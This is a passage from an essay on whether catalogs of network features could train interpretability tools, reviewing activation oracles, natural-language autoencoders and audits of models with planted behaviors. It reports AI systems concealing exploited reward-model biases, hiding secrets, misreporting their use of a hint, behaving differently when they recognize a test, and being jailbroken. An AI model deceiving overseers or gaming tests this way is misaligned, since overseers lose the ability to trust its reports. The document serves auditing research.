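| Description | Names of the protein and its atoms, under common rules | "Percent symbols marking numerical values representing proportions or rates" |
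| Underlying measurements | For an X-ray structure, the strengths of the diffracted spots | Activations, which anyone with the model and the text can calculate again |
| Quality measures | Resolution, R and a validation report | A description score of 0.95 |
| Agreement with a repeat | Normally the same fold | A cosine similarity of 0.75 to its counterpart |

The feature's activations are better data than most biologists can get, because they are exact and easy to reproduce. An engineer could safely use them as training labels for a program that predicts when the feature is active. The description is a less reliable label because a language model inferred it from a sample of passages. The description of feature 5456 also mentions percentage symbols and scored 0.97, so the two runs agree well here. Most of the features in those two SAEs had no match like this.

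## Do tools trained on interpretability data work?

A trained interpreter learns from examples that pair a network's activations with correct answers. Engineers can take the answers from a catalog of features, much as DeepMind took structures from the PDB. They can also generate questions whose answers they already know, or train on text and activations without labeling either. Interpreters of each kind have beaten simpler methods on some tests. But they also make up plausible answers, and their scores depend heavily on how researchers set up the tests.

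### Catalog descriptions as training labels

The closest parallel to AlphaFold is *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). Li, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained existing models further, to describe features of Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open models. The features came from a version of Llama Scope with about 131,000 per layer, and the descriptions came from Neuronpedia.

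For each example, the researchers inserted a feature's direction into the explainer model at a point where a word would normally go, along with a question about what kind of text activates it. Training then reduced the loss

L = −log p(E | v, ℓ).

Here v is the direction, ℓ is its layer, and p(E | v, ℓ) is the probability the explainer assigns to the catalog's description E. They held back 1,550 features for testing.

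In the first test, a language model graded how closely each new description matched the catalog's. In the second, which OpenAI had used for neurons, another model predicted activations from the description, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Li and colleagues also applied the second test to whole activations and to the differences between activations for two similar sentences, neither of which was in the training data.

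One baseline found the training feature with the most similar direction and copied its description, much as template-based modeling copies the structure of a related protein. Another asked Llama to describe the feature without any fine-tuning and kept the best of five attempts. All scores are out of 100:

| Method | Match with catalog | Activity of held-out features | Whole activations | Differences |
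|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Copying the nearest feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| The catalog's own descriptions | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

Fine-tuned Llama clearly did more than copy the nearest entry. But on whole activations it scored only about six points higher than Llama without fine-tuning, so it had much of that ability before it was trained on the catalog.

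The explainer's descriptions predicted activity slightly better than the catalog's did. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in the catalog. A model trained on many imperfect descriptions may average out some of the errors. The check is not fully independent, because they also used Neuronpedia descriptions to train the model that predicts activity.

Trained on only 1,024 features per layer (about 32,000 in all, or 0.8% of the training set), Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores. On three of the four measures, this was better than copying the nearest feature from the full set. OpenFold also kept most of its early accuracy with a small share of the archive. The reason may be similar, since both had other information to draw on. OpenFold used alignments, and Llama had already learned from an enormous amount of text.

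Explainers worked best on models like themselves. Qwen3 8B is about the same size as Llama 3.1 8B but was much worse at explaining Llama's whole activations. A version of Llama almost nine times as large was also much worse, while the slightly older Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. One AlphaFold network can predict the structures of proteins from every organism, but engineers would probably have to train a new explainer, with new descriptions, for each family of language models.

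### Experimental results as training labels

Li and colleagues also trained explainers to predict the results of experiments on a model. These results resemble the PDB's ground truth more than written descriptions do, because nobody has to interpret them.

The first experiment tested whether models could predict the results of activation patching. While a model completes the phrase "Paris is the capital of," researchers replace one of its activations with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of." The answer may change from France to Italy or stay the same. After being trained to predict the outcome, Qwen3 8B correctly predicted both whether its own answer would change and what it would be in 64% of cases. Llama was correct in 54% of cases when trained to predict Qwen's answers, and Qwen without this training was correct in 5%.

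In the second experiment, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and asked what the model would answer without it. Qwen was right 83% of the time after training, compared with 58% for Llama and 9% for Qwen without training. Before training, Qwen predicted a different answer in only 8.6% of cases, although removing the hint changed its answer in about half.

An engineer can produce any number of labels like these by running the model twice, without a dictionary of features. But each test used only one kind of sentence or question, so the results don't show how well the skill would carry over to other experiments.

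### Questions with known answers

Another way to avoid describing features is to control what the model is processing. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 method called LatentQA. To create LatentQA's training data, researchers give a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and record its activations during the conversation. They then ask an interpreter a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The interpreter receives the activations but not the conversation, and the researchers know the right answer from the instruction.

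Karvonen and colleagues added two sources of training data. They turned seven existing data sets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They also trained the interpreter to use activations from a short stretch of text to predict up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that came before or after it. This task needs no labels, so it works with any text, much as AlphaFold 2 learned from unlabeled sequences by filling in hidden amino acids.

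They called the resulting interpreters activation oracles. To enter an activation v, they put a placeholder in the question and changed the oracle's own activation h at that position to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.

The fraction scales v to a length of one without changing its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes the result as long as the activation already there. The oracle can therefore accept activations of very different sizes. Training used about a million examples and, for Qwen3 8B, took only 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

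The researchers tested the oracles on models with deliberately planted secrets. In one set of 20, each model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On models that followed a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. Simpler methods were still competitive. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, having the model continue a message that began with words like "The secret is" worked better than the oracle.

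An interpreter might score well just by recovering the model's input text. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on facts about 100 fictional people and recording activations when the input contained only a person's name. When asked for a fact such as the person's favorite food, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles recovered some information that was not in the input, but not reliably.

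Both more data and more varied data improved results. Of the 12 combinations of model and task the researchers tested, 10 gave their best results with all three sources of training data. In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the total at 400,000 examples but devoted 60% of them to predicting nearby text. Scores rose on most tests, even though the oracle trained on fewer questions with known answers. Using the full million examples raised scores further.

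The oracles are often wrong, and their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. Biologists can use AlphaFold's confidence score to decide which parts of a prediction to trust, but an oracle's wrong answers are hard to tell from its correct ones.

### Adding catalog entries to the mixture

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a catalog would improve an activation oracle. They trained SAEs on three layers of Qwen3 8B, generated descriptions for 20,000 features from each layer, and kept the descriptions that scored above 80%. The process cost roughly $1,000 and left about 45,000 descriptions. They turned each description into four yes-or-no questions. For a feature that was active on scenes in sports stadiums, the oracle might have to answer whether the feature was related to stadiums, or whether it was related to libraries. In another task, the oracle had to produce the passages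 that activated a feature most.

The oracle became much better at describing features, but was still no better than GPT-5 mini, the general-purpose language model used as a baseline. It improved modestly on some classification tasks, but hardly at all on the tests with planted secrets, where it sometimes got slightly worse. Karvonen and colleagues left the catalog data out of the final training mixture.

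This was a preliminary experiment on one model, and a larger or more accurate catalog might have done better. The result may have been poor because a feature is a single direction, while a real activation combines many. That can't be the whole explanation, because the explainer that Li and colleagues trained on single features still did fairly well on whole activations.

### Learning from the text that follows

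An interpreter can also learn from activations without any questions or descriptions at first. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, describe one from the research organization Transluce. They cut passages of web text into three stretches of 16 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B processes the first two, and an encoder compresses each activation a from the middle stretch:

a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b).

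W_enc a + b gives a score for each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb converts the result into input for the decoder, an adapted copy of Llama. The decoder predicts the third stretch of text from the compressed activations and any of that stretch it has already processed. The encoder and decoder are both trained to reduce the decoder's prediction errors, so the encoder learns concepts that help predict what comes next.

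Huang and colleagues then kept the encoder fixed and fine-tuned the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married. They tested the decoder on tasks unlike these questions.

In one test, the researchers used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the prompt presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for both LatentQA and asking Llama directly. On another jailbreak, the compression discarded too much information, and the decoder's success rate more than tripled when the researchers removed the compression.

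In another test, Llama had to give a large prime number, and the prompt included the answer as a "top-secret shortcut." When asked afterward whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to claim it had found the number with a clever trick. The decoder revealed the hint much more often and did best without the compression. LatentQA was a close second.

Training on more text improved the results on these tests, up to 72 million tokens. The encoder's concepts also became easier to describe, but that improvement leveled off between 72 and 144 million tokens. Huang and colleagues suspect that it leveled off because predicting text is too easy a task.

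They also tried replacing the encoder with an SAE's encoder, the part of a catalog that identifies active features. When they trained the decoder with this fixed encoder, it did poorly on questions about users. But the SAE's dictionary was better for people to read in this study, in that it more often had a concept that directly matched an idea they had artificially added to Llama's activations.

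The decoder's more surprising answers are hard to check. Llama usually gives safety as its reason for refusing a harmful request, but the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to concern about legal liability. Huang and colleagues found a concept related to legal contexts among the most active concepts in 48 of 50 refusals. This only weakly supports the decoder's answer, because the description of that concept also mentions periods and references to future events, which occur in all kinds of text.

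### Descriptions that another network can decode

Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders produce a written description of an activation without being given a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) made two modified copies of the model they were studying. The first, the verbalizer, takes an activation h and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

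The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions, and training makes it more likely to produce those that give a smaller error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor trains at the same time to make better estimates from the descriptions. The researchers measured progress by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

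This formula doesn't require the text to be readable English. The two copies could develop a private code, and some early runs did produce garbled text as the FVE rose. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style of those summaries. Training on the summaries alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the training steps adding roughly the same amount.

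These descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model's answer and before any obvious clue in the user's message. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data.

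They also checked whether the descriptions captured something that affects the model's output. When Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit," the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude wrote a rhyme about a mouse or a house instead, though some of the lines were odd.

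### True, false and useful descriptions

Natural-language autoencoders make many false statements about the text a model is processing. In one example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Statements were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens.

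Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training method allows such errors. Successful reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the description is true. The name of the wrong Korean chronicle may still help the reconstructor find the right activation. Consistent with this argument, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false statements related to the text worsened reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false statements. Deleting true statements worsened it most, so accuracy helps on average, but the differences were too noisy to show whether an individual statement was true.

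Researchers can check statements about the text against the text itself, but statements about the model's reasoning are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for descriptions suggesting that Claude had recognized a conversation as a test. They found such descriptions in more than 5% of the transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test in its answers. The descriptions tended to be less frequent when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model distinguishes tests from real use, but point out that it could reflect the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

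Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, a misleading hint or a fabrication. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training could make some results worse. Bazzani and Mossing also extended the method to use activations from more than one layer and position, handle long transcripts better and make fewer false claims, and these extensions improved the test results.

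A verbalizer can also serve as the starting point for an activation oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned several verbalizers on LatentQA's questions, and the resulting oracles did better than one trained on the questions alone. But oracles that first learned to reproduce the preceding text were often about as good and took less compute to train. The scores also shifted by up to 10 percentage points when the researchers reworded a question.

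### Auditing a model with a planted motive

In a harder test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Many language models are trained using a reward model, a program that scores their answers. The researchers who altered Haiku first trained it on documents about an invented study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

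An auditing agent, also a language model, had to discover that Haiku knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models. The agent could succeed using only conversation and a natural-language autoencoder, without access to Haiku's training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. For instance, they had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but the agents never cited one for biased reward models in their reports.

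Neither tool trained on the invented documents, but the comparison was not quite even because the autoencoder began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained some of what it was supposed to find. Its success also depended on the layer. Output from autoencoders for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias. The autoencoder helped the agent find the motive but did not significantly increase the number of biases the agent found.

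### Results depend on how the behavior was planted

CASP's organizers could test predictions on natural proteins, but interpretability researchers usually have to make their own test cases, because nobody knows the right answers for an ordinary model. They call a model with a planted behavior a model organism. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., July 2026) reported that the way researchers plant a behavior strongly affects how easily interpretability tools find it.

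The researchers made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless behaviors: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. Some models learned the behavior from sample conversations, others from invented documents, and a third group from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. For some of this third group, the researchers added the behavior during the model's original training instead of afterward.

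They also made 96 "students," ordinary models that learned a behavior by imitating another model's answers. For every behavior, they adjusted the training so that the models being compared showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a tool might do better on one model only because the behavior was stronger.

A language model that did not know the planted behavior then tried to identify it from an activation oracle's answers. Its average success rates varied widely:

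| How the model acquired the behavior | Behavior identified |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, with pairs of answers worked into the original training | 10.8% |
| Student, all types | 16.3% |
| Student of a model trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Student of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Student of a model trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training may leave traces of its unnatural data that make the behavior easier to find. A student model might not pick up those traces because it learns only from another model's ordinary answers. Other training choices had less predictable effects. Mixing unrelated text into the training data made some behaviors harder for the oracle to find and others easier. The ranking of training methods also changed from one behavior to another.

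These models had only about a billion parameters, and larger models with harmful behaviors may give different results. The main tests also made the oracle's task easier by providing the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's. Researchers auditing a real model often have no original to compare it with.

Success on a single planted behavior is therefore weak evidence that an interpreter works. The 21% score for finding secret words and the successful audit of Haiku both involved models that researchers had altered in particular ways, and the same tools might do much worse on models that acquired the same behavior differently. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made by several methods, including student models, and matching those models on how strongly they show the behavior.

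### Have catalogs supplied the useful training data?

So far, the evidence favors training tools on the automatic signals rather than on catalogs. One tool trained on catalogs clearly works, but its main use is to write more catalog entries. The more general interpreters were trained mostly on material that is easier to produce: web text, existing data sets, and questions or summaries written by language models. When Karvonen and colleagues added catalog entries to this material, the oracle did not get better at finding secrets. A fixed SAE encoder also did worse than one trained together with its decoder.

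That evidence is thin. Nobody in these studies trained a general interpreter on millions of feature descriptions, and the tools have not all been evaluated on the same test. Karvonen and colleagues paid about two cents for each description they kept, so a million would cost roughly $20,000, which a laboratory could afford. Catalogs of experimental results would also be worth testing, since models learned to predict the effects of patching and of removing hints much better than they could without training.

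SAE features have been more useful for checking what the trained interpreters produce. In one case, a faulty calculator returned 492, but Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the calculator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced how individual SAE features influenced the answer. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while Claude was processing the question, and it outweighed a feature for the calculator's result.

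## Does the protein case support cataloging a neural network exhaustively?

AlphaFold's success suggests an argument for cataloging neural networks as completely as possible. The argument has no particular owner, but it can be written as five premises and a conclusion:

1. The PDB was most valuable as training data for AlphaFold.
2. AlphaFold could learn so much because the archive was so complete.
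3. A catalog of a network's parts would resemble the PDB in the ways that matter for training.
4. No cheaper training data would work as well.
5. An interpreter trained on the catalog would be useful even if nobody understood how it worked.

Conclusion: AI laboratories should catalog their networks exhaustively, mainly to train interpreters.

The closest argument in print is Jacob Steinhardt's *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). He proposes training AI assistants on tasks that they can do well only by learning something about a network's internal structure. His example is the predictive concept decoder, which he built with Huang and colleagues and which learns by predicting a model's text from its activations. But Steinhardt doesn't mention proteins, and his method doesn't need a catalog.

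### Testing the premises

Training AlphaFold was the PDB's greatest contribution to structure prediction, but may not have been its greatest overall (premise 1). Chemists had used its structures to design drugs for decades before AlphaFold. *Framework for an AI-Ready ARPES Community Database* (2026), a plan for a shared collection of physics data, points out that the PDB was created because biologists needed a lasting record, and "was not created for AlphaFold." If AlphaFold had failed, they would still have had a useful archive. If few people consulted a catalog of a network's features, its funders would be relying on its value as training data alone.

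AlphaFold succeeded even though the PDB was far from complete (premise 2). OpenFold kept most of its early accuracy when trained on less than a tenth of the protein chains, as long as they were varied. By analogy, a varied sample of a network's features might be enough to train a good interpreter. However, AlphaFold did worst on exceptions, such as proteins with a second fold. Exceptions are especially important to safety researchers, because a model might behave badly only in rare circumstances, and a sample could easily miss the features involved.

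Some researchers have wanted a full list of a model's feature types for a reason unrelated to training data, which is to check whether any are dangerous. This proposal is called enumerative safety. *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, a published dialogue, includes the objections that the procedure is "very poorly specified" and that deception could be so diffuse that no single part of the model is deceptive. In that case, even an exhaustive catalog might not reveal it. Researchers would also need a way to know when the list was complete, and larger SAE dictionaries keep revealing new features.

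Some training data is already easier to produce than catalog entries (premise 4). Steinhardt suggests having an assistant predict the results of interventions, or find which neurons to switch off to stop a particular behavior. A computer can generate and grade these examples without written labels. In the experiments so far, general interpreters have learned more from ordinary text and questions with known answers than from catalog entries, but nobody has yet tried training one on millions of entries.

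### How similar are proteins and networks?

To learn from the PDB, AlphaFold's engineers relied on several properties of proteins and of the archive. Neural networks have some of these properties (premise 3):

| What helped AlphaFold | Proteins | Neural networks | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed target | Most proteins in the PDB have one main shape | Two SAEs can find different features in the same network | The effect of a specific change to a network is a fixed target, but a list of features is not |
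| Ground truth | Experiments that don't depend on the prediction | Exact activations, but mostly machine-written descriptions | Results of experiments on a network make better labels than descriptions |
| A common format | One archive with shared rules and identifiers | A separate numbering for each SAE | Laboratories could agree on a format, as crystallographers did |
| A blind test | CASP, every two years since 1994 | Occasional audits of models with planted behaviors | Planted behaviors may be easier to find than natural ones |
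| Transfer from one record to another | Proteins share ancestors and chemistry | Interpreters work best on models similar to those in their training data | Transfer would improve if the same features recur across models |
| Plentiful unlabeled data | Billions of sequences | Practically unlimited text and activations | Activations may not contain a clue as useful as coevolution |
| An object that stays the same | Old structures remain useful | Developers replace leading models within months | A catalog of a network has much less time to pay off |

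The most serious difference is that models are replaced quickly. Biologists had been adding to the PDB for almost fifty years when AlphaFold 2 succeeded, and their oldest entries still described proteins that exist. When Google DeepMind's researchers moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, they had to train a new set of SAEs. Training data for an interpreter therefore has to be quick and inexpensive enough to produce again for each new model. An activation oracle for a small model takes hours to train, but having people check millions of feature descriptions would take much longer and cost far more.

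A catalog would stay useful longer if the same features appeared in many models. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They called this idea universality and described it as deliberately speculative. If it is true, a catalog of one network could help researchers interpret the next, much as known folds help with new proteins.

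The evidence from trained interpreters is mixed, because they have transferred well between closely related models but less well between model families. The instability of SAE features doesn't settle the question either, because two SAEs can divide up the same network differently. A better test would be to train an interpreter on several model families and try it on one left out of training. Ahdritz and colleagues tested OpenFold in a similar way by leaving whole groups of folds out of its training data.

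Networks are also much easier to experiment on than proteins, because researchers can measure and alter them at will. A biochemist who wants to know what a mutation does usually has to make the altered protein, while an AI researcher only has to change the network and run it again. A large training set would therefore be easier to build, but it would consist of experimental results and would not require a description of every feature.

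The nearest equivalent to CASP is an audit in which one group trains a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers try to discover it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, recommends such tests. Barez and colleagues note that the organizers of one such audit could compare techniques because the teams used different ones. But the organizers knew only about the goal they had planted, while CASP's organizers had measurements of natural proteins.

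The analogy therefore supports collecting a large and varied set of measurements from networks, but gives little support for describing every feature, because the list of features is the part of the comparison that least resembles the PDB.

### What should interpretability aim for?

Researchers disagree about the purpose of interpretability, and different purposes call for different catalogs. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants to understand networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares current methods to debugging software by printing messages while it runs. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture may mislead. He wants something more like a real debugger, which lets a programmer inspect what the software is doing. This would be most valuable when two explanations fit the same behavior, such as when a model could be either cooperative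 or scheming (hiding its real goal). Gao also expects future AI to differ greatly from today's models and wants knowledge that will still apply to it.

Gao proposes demanding tests of progress. In one, researchers replace a network's activations with activations predicted from the written explanations of its features, then check whether the network still performs as well. In another, they check whether a proposed circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behavior. Gao says every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones for now.

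He does see progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. Gao and his coworkers later explained behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but they trained new models designed to have simpler circuits, so the two results are not directly comparable.

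Gao hopes researchers can produce a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and find motifs in it that recur in larger models, much as biologists discovered recurring protein folds. A catalog for this purpose could cover a single small network, but its entries would have to be very thorough, including a feature's effects on other parts of the network as well as the text that activates it. The main benefit would come from people studying the catalog.

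Olah has similar long-term aims. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) treats superposition as the problem to solve first, with larger models to follow. In a separate essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research, he compares interpretable neurons to variables in a computer program and suggests that finding and understanding them is "arguably" the central task. This comparison offers the best case for an exhaustive catalog, because a programmer who doesn't know what some of the variables mean can't be sure what the program does.

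A reader of Gao's post replied that no one can completely understand an AI model, because it contains too much of the world's detail for a person to hold in mind. Looking up only the relevant parts would not be enough, because a researcher would still have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model changes the answer.

Nanda's team has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now chooses a problem that matters for safety, finds a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. Their main example is Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0% on existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognizing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with being tested, and when they subtracted it, the model misbehaved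 about 8% of the time. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

Nanda and colleagues think they made mistakes in their work on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 trying to make reconstructions more accurate with fewer active features, without knowing how much accuracy they needed. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers based on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

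On this view, a catalog can have gaps, and it is worth extending only if it helps with a task that matters. Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda suggests that detecting 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, would be a real help if other techniques filled the gaps. Nanda and colleagues also support work on data sets once researchers have identified a problem the data would solve.

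One critic of Nanda and colleagues' post argued that nobody can predict how the most important discoveries will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. The PDB partly supports this criticism, since its founders could not have planned for AlphaFold. But crystallographers had immediate uses for the archive, so even a pragmatic funder could have supported it. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but they expect too many already do.

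Other researchers want to build models that are interpretable from the start. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Guide Labs, first built a library of concepts called Atlas. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts. They then trained a program to find these concepts in new text and used it to label over a trillion tokens.

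Guide Labs used the labels to train Steerling-8B, a language model with an extra stage for concepts just before its output. In simplified form, the score for a possible token y is

ℓ_y = Σₖ cₖ(eₖ · W_y) + r · W_y.

Here cₖ is the strength of concept k, eₖ is its direction, and W_y is the list of numbers the model uses to score token y. The last term, r, covers everything the known concepts leave out. If a concept has a strength of 2 and eₖ · W_y is 0.6, it adds 1.2 to the token's score, and setting its strength to zero removes that amount. The formula explains only the final step, not how the earlier layers calculated each concept's strength.

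Madsen and colleagues report that the concept stage makes up 4% of the model's parameters and that the drop in performance it caused did not grow with scale. On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are the company's own results, and Steerling-8B is a small model by current standards.

Atlas is the clearest example of a catalog built for training a machine. It describes text, not the parts of one network, so engineers could reuse it for their next model even though models are replaced so quickly. But the method requires training a model with the concept stage in place, so it can't explain the models that other companies have already trained.

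### Can one opaque network vouch for another?

The most serious doubt about using an interpreter that nobody understands (premise 5) is that developers would be relying on one opaque network to check the safety of another. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post critical of Nanda and colleagues' approach, warns that a natural-language autoencoder can "hallucinate the cognition you're trying to monitor." Barez and colleagues add that a systematic error in one explainer can affect every feature it describes. If developers use the explainer's output to improve models that later serve as interpreters, the errors may reinforce one another.

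Steinhardt would make the interpreter easier to inspect by passing its information through a short list of concepts that people can read. This may make the interpreter less accurate, as it sometimes did with the predictive concept decoder.

Biologists trusted AlphaFold before they understood how it worked, because they could compare its predictions with measured structures. AI researchers can similarly test an interpreter's explanations with experiments. If the interpreter attributes a model's refusal to a concern about legal liability, researchers can suppress the feature for that concern and see whether the model still refuses. If it attributes an answer to a particular fact, they can substitute a different fact in the activations and see whether the answer changes to match.

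Researchers can also test an interpreter on behaviors and model families that were not in its training data. Barez and colleagues recommend rewording questions to see whether the answers stay consistent, and checking whether the interpreter's confidence matches its accuracy. They also suggest that experts review a random sample of automated explanations, such as 5%.

These checks can miss important features. Networks can compensate when researchers disable one part, so a feature may have been important even if suppressing it has no visible effect. Several explanations can also fit the same results. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a topic in abstract algebra. One team explained the networks' method in 2023. Another argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, a third team showed that both were incomplete.

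Held-out tests provide evidence only about cases similar to those tested. If an interpreter is right in all n randomly chosen cases, researchers can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below p, where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 1,000 cases, p is about 0.3%. But that figure would not cover a hidden behavior whose trigger nobody had included in the tests. Barez and colleagues say that a model's reports about itself cannot establish that it has no hidden goals. Reports from a separate interpreter cannot establish this either. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined, since finding no deception in 30% of its computations is little evidence about the other 70%.

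An interpreter's reports can also affect the model it monitors, whereas AlphaFold's predictions can't change how a protein folds. If developers train a model to avoid reports of deception, it may learn to deceive in ways the interpreter misses. A commenter on Gao's post thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can be. Developers could reduce the risk by using some interpreters only for checks and not in training. Even then, an opaque interpreter is better suited to finding problems, which people can confirm by other means, than to certifying that a model has none.

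### Designing a catalog for machines

A catalog meant for training would consist mainly of experiments rather than labeled features. Each record would contain the model version, the input text, the exact change researchers made to the activations, and the output before and after that change. In the activation-patching test with Paris and Rome, a reader may only want to know whether the answer changed from France to Italy, but for training it would be better to record the probability of every possible next token, since small changes in those probabilities are also informative. A written description of the result could be optional.

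The catalog should also include changes that have no effect, because an interpreter needs such examples to learn which changes don't matter. The PDB has a similar gap because it consists mostly of proteins that fold, which may be one reason AlphaFold failed to detect destabilizing mutations.

Angle-resolved photoemission spectroscopy (ARPES) uses light to knock electrons out of a material and measures their energies and directions. The results depend on the experimental conditions and on each laboratory's analysis, so *Framework for an AI-Ready ARPES Community Database* recommends keeping the original measurements, along with standard formats, common benchmarks, and grades for data quality. Earlier structural databases had made only processed results available.

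An SAE feature is also a processed result, because it depends on the SAE's settings and random seed. A catalog should therefore keep what researchers need to recalculate the activations, so they can apply better methods later. For an open model, the input text and the exact model version would usually be enough, so the catalog would not need to store petabytes of activations. A company that keeps its model private would have to store the activations or run new experiments for other researchers.

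A model trained to interpret networks would probably learn more from a sample of several model families than from every feature of one model, though a person studying that one model might want the full catalog. The sample should include versions saved at different stages of training and behaviors that researchers planted in different ways, and it should overrepresent rare behaviors. Engineers could give near-duplicates less weight when training the interpreter, as DeepMind did with the PDB when training AlphaFold.

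The organizers would also need to keep some records secret for a blind test. They could withhold whole families of models and types of behavior so that the test records don't closely resemble the training data.

People would still need some readable entries to check the interpreter's answers, but a random sample would be enough. Checking 10,000 descriptions would cost $40,000 at the $4 per description that Oikarinen and colleagues achieved for image models, and probably more for a language model.
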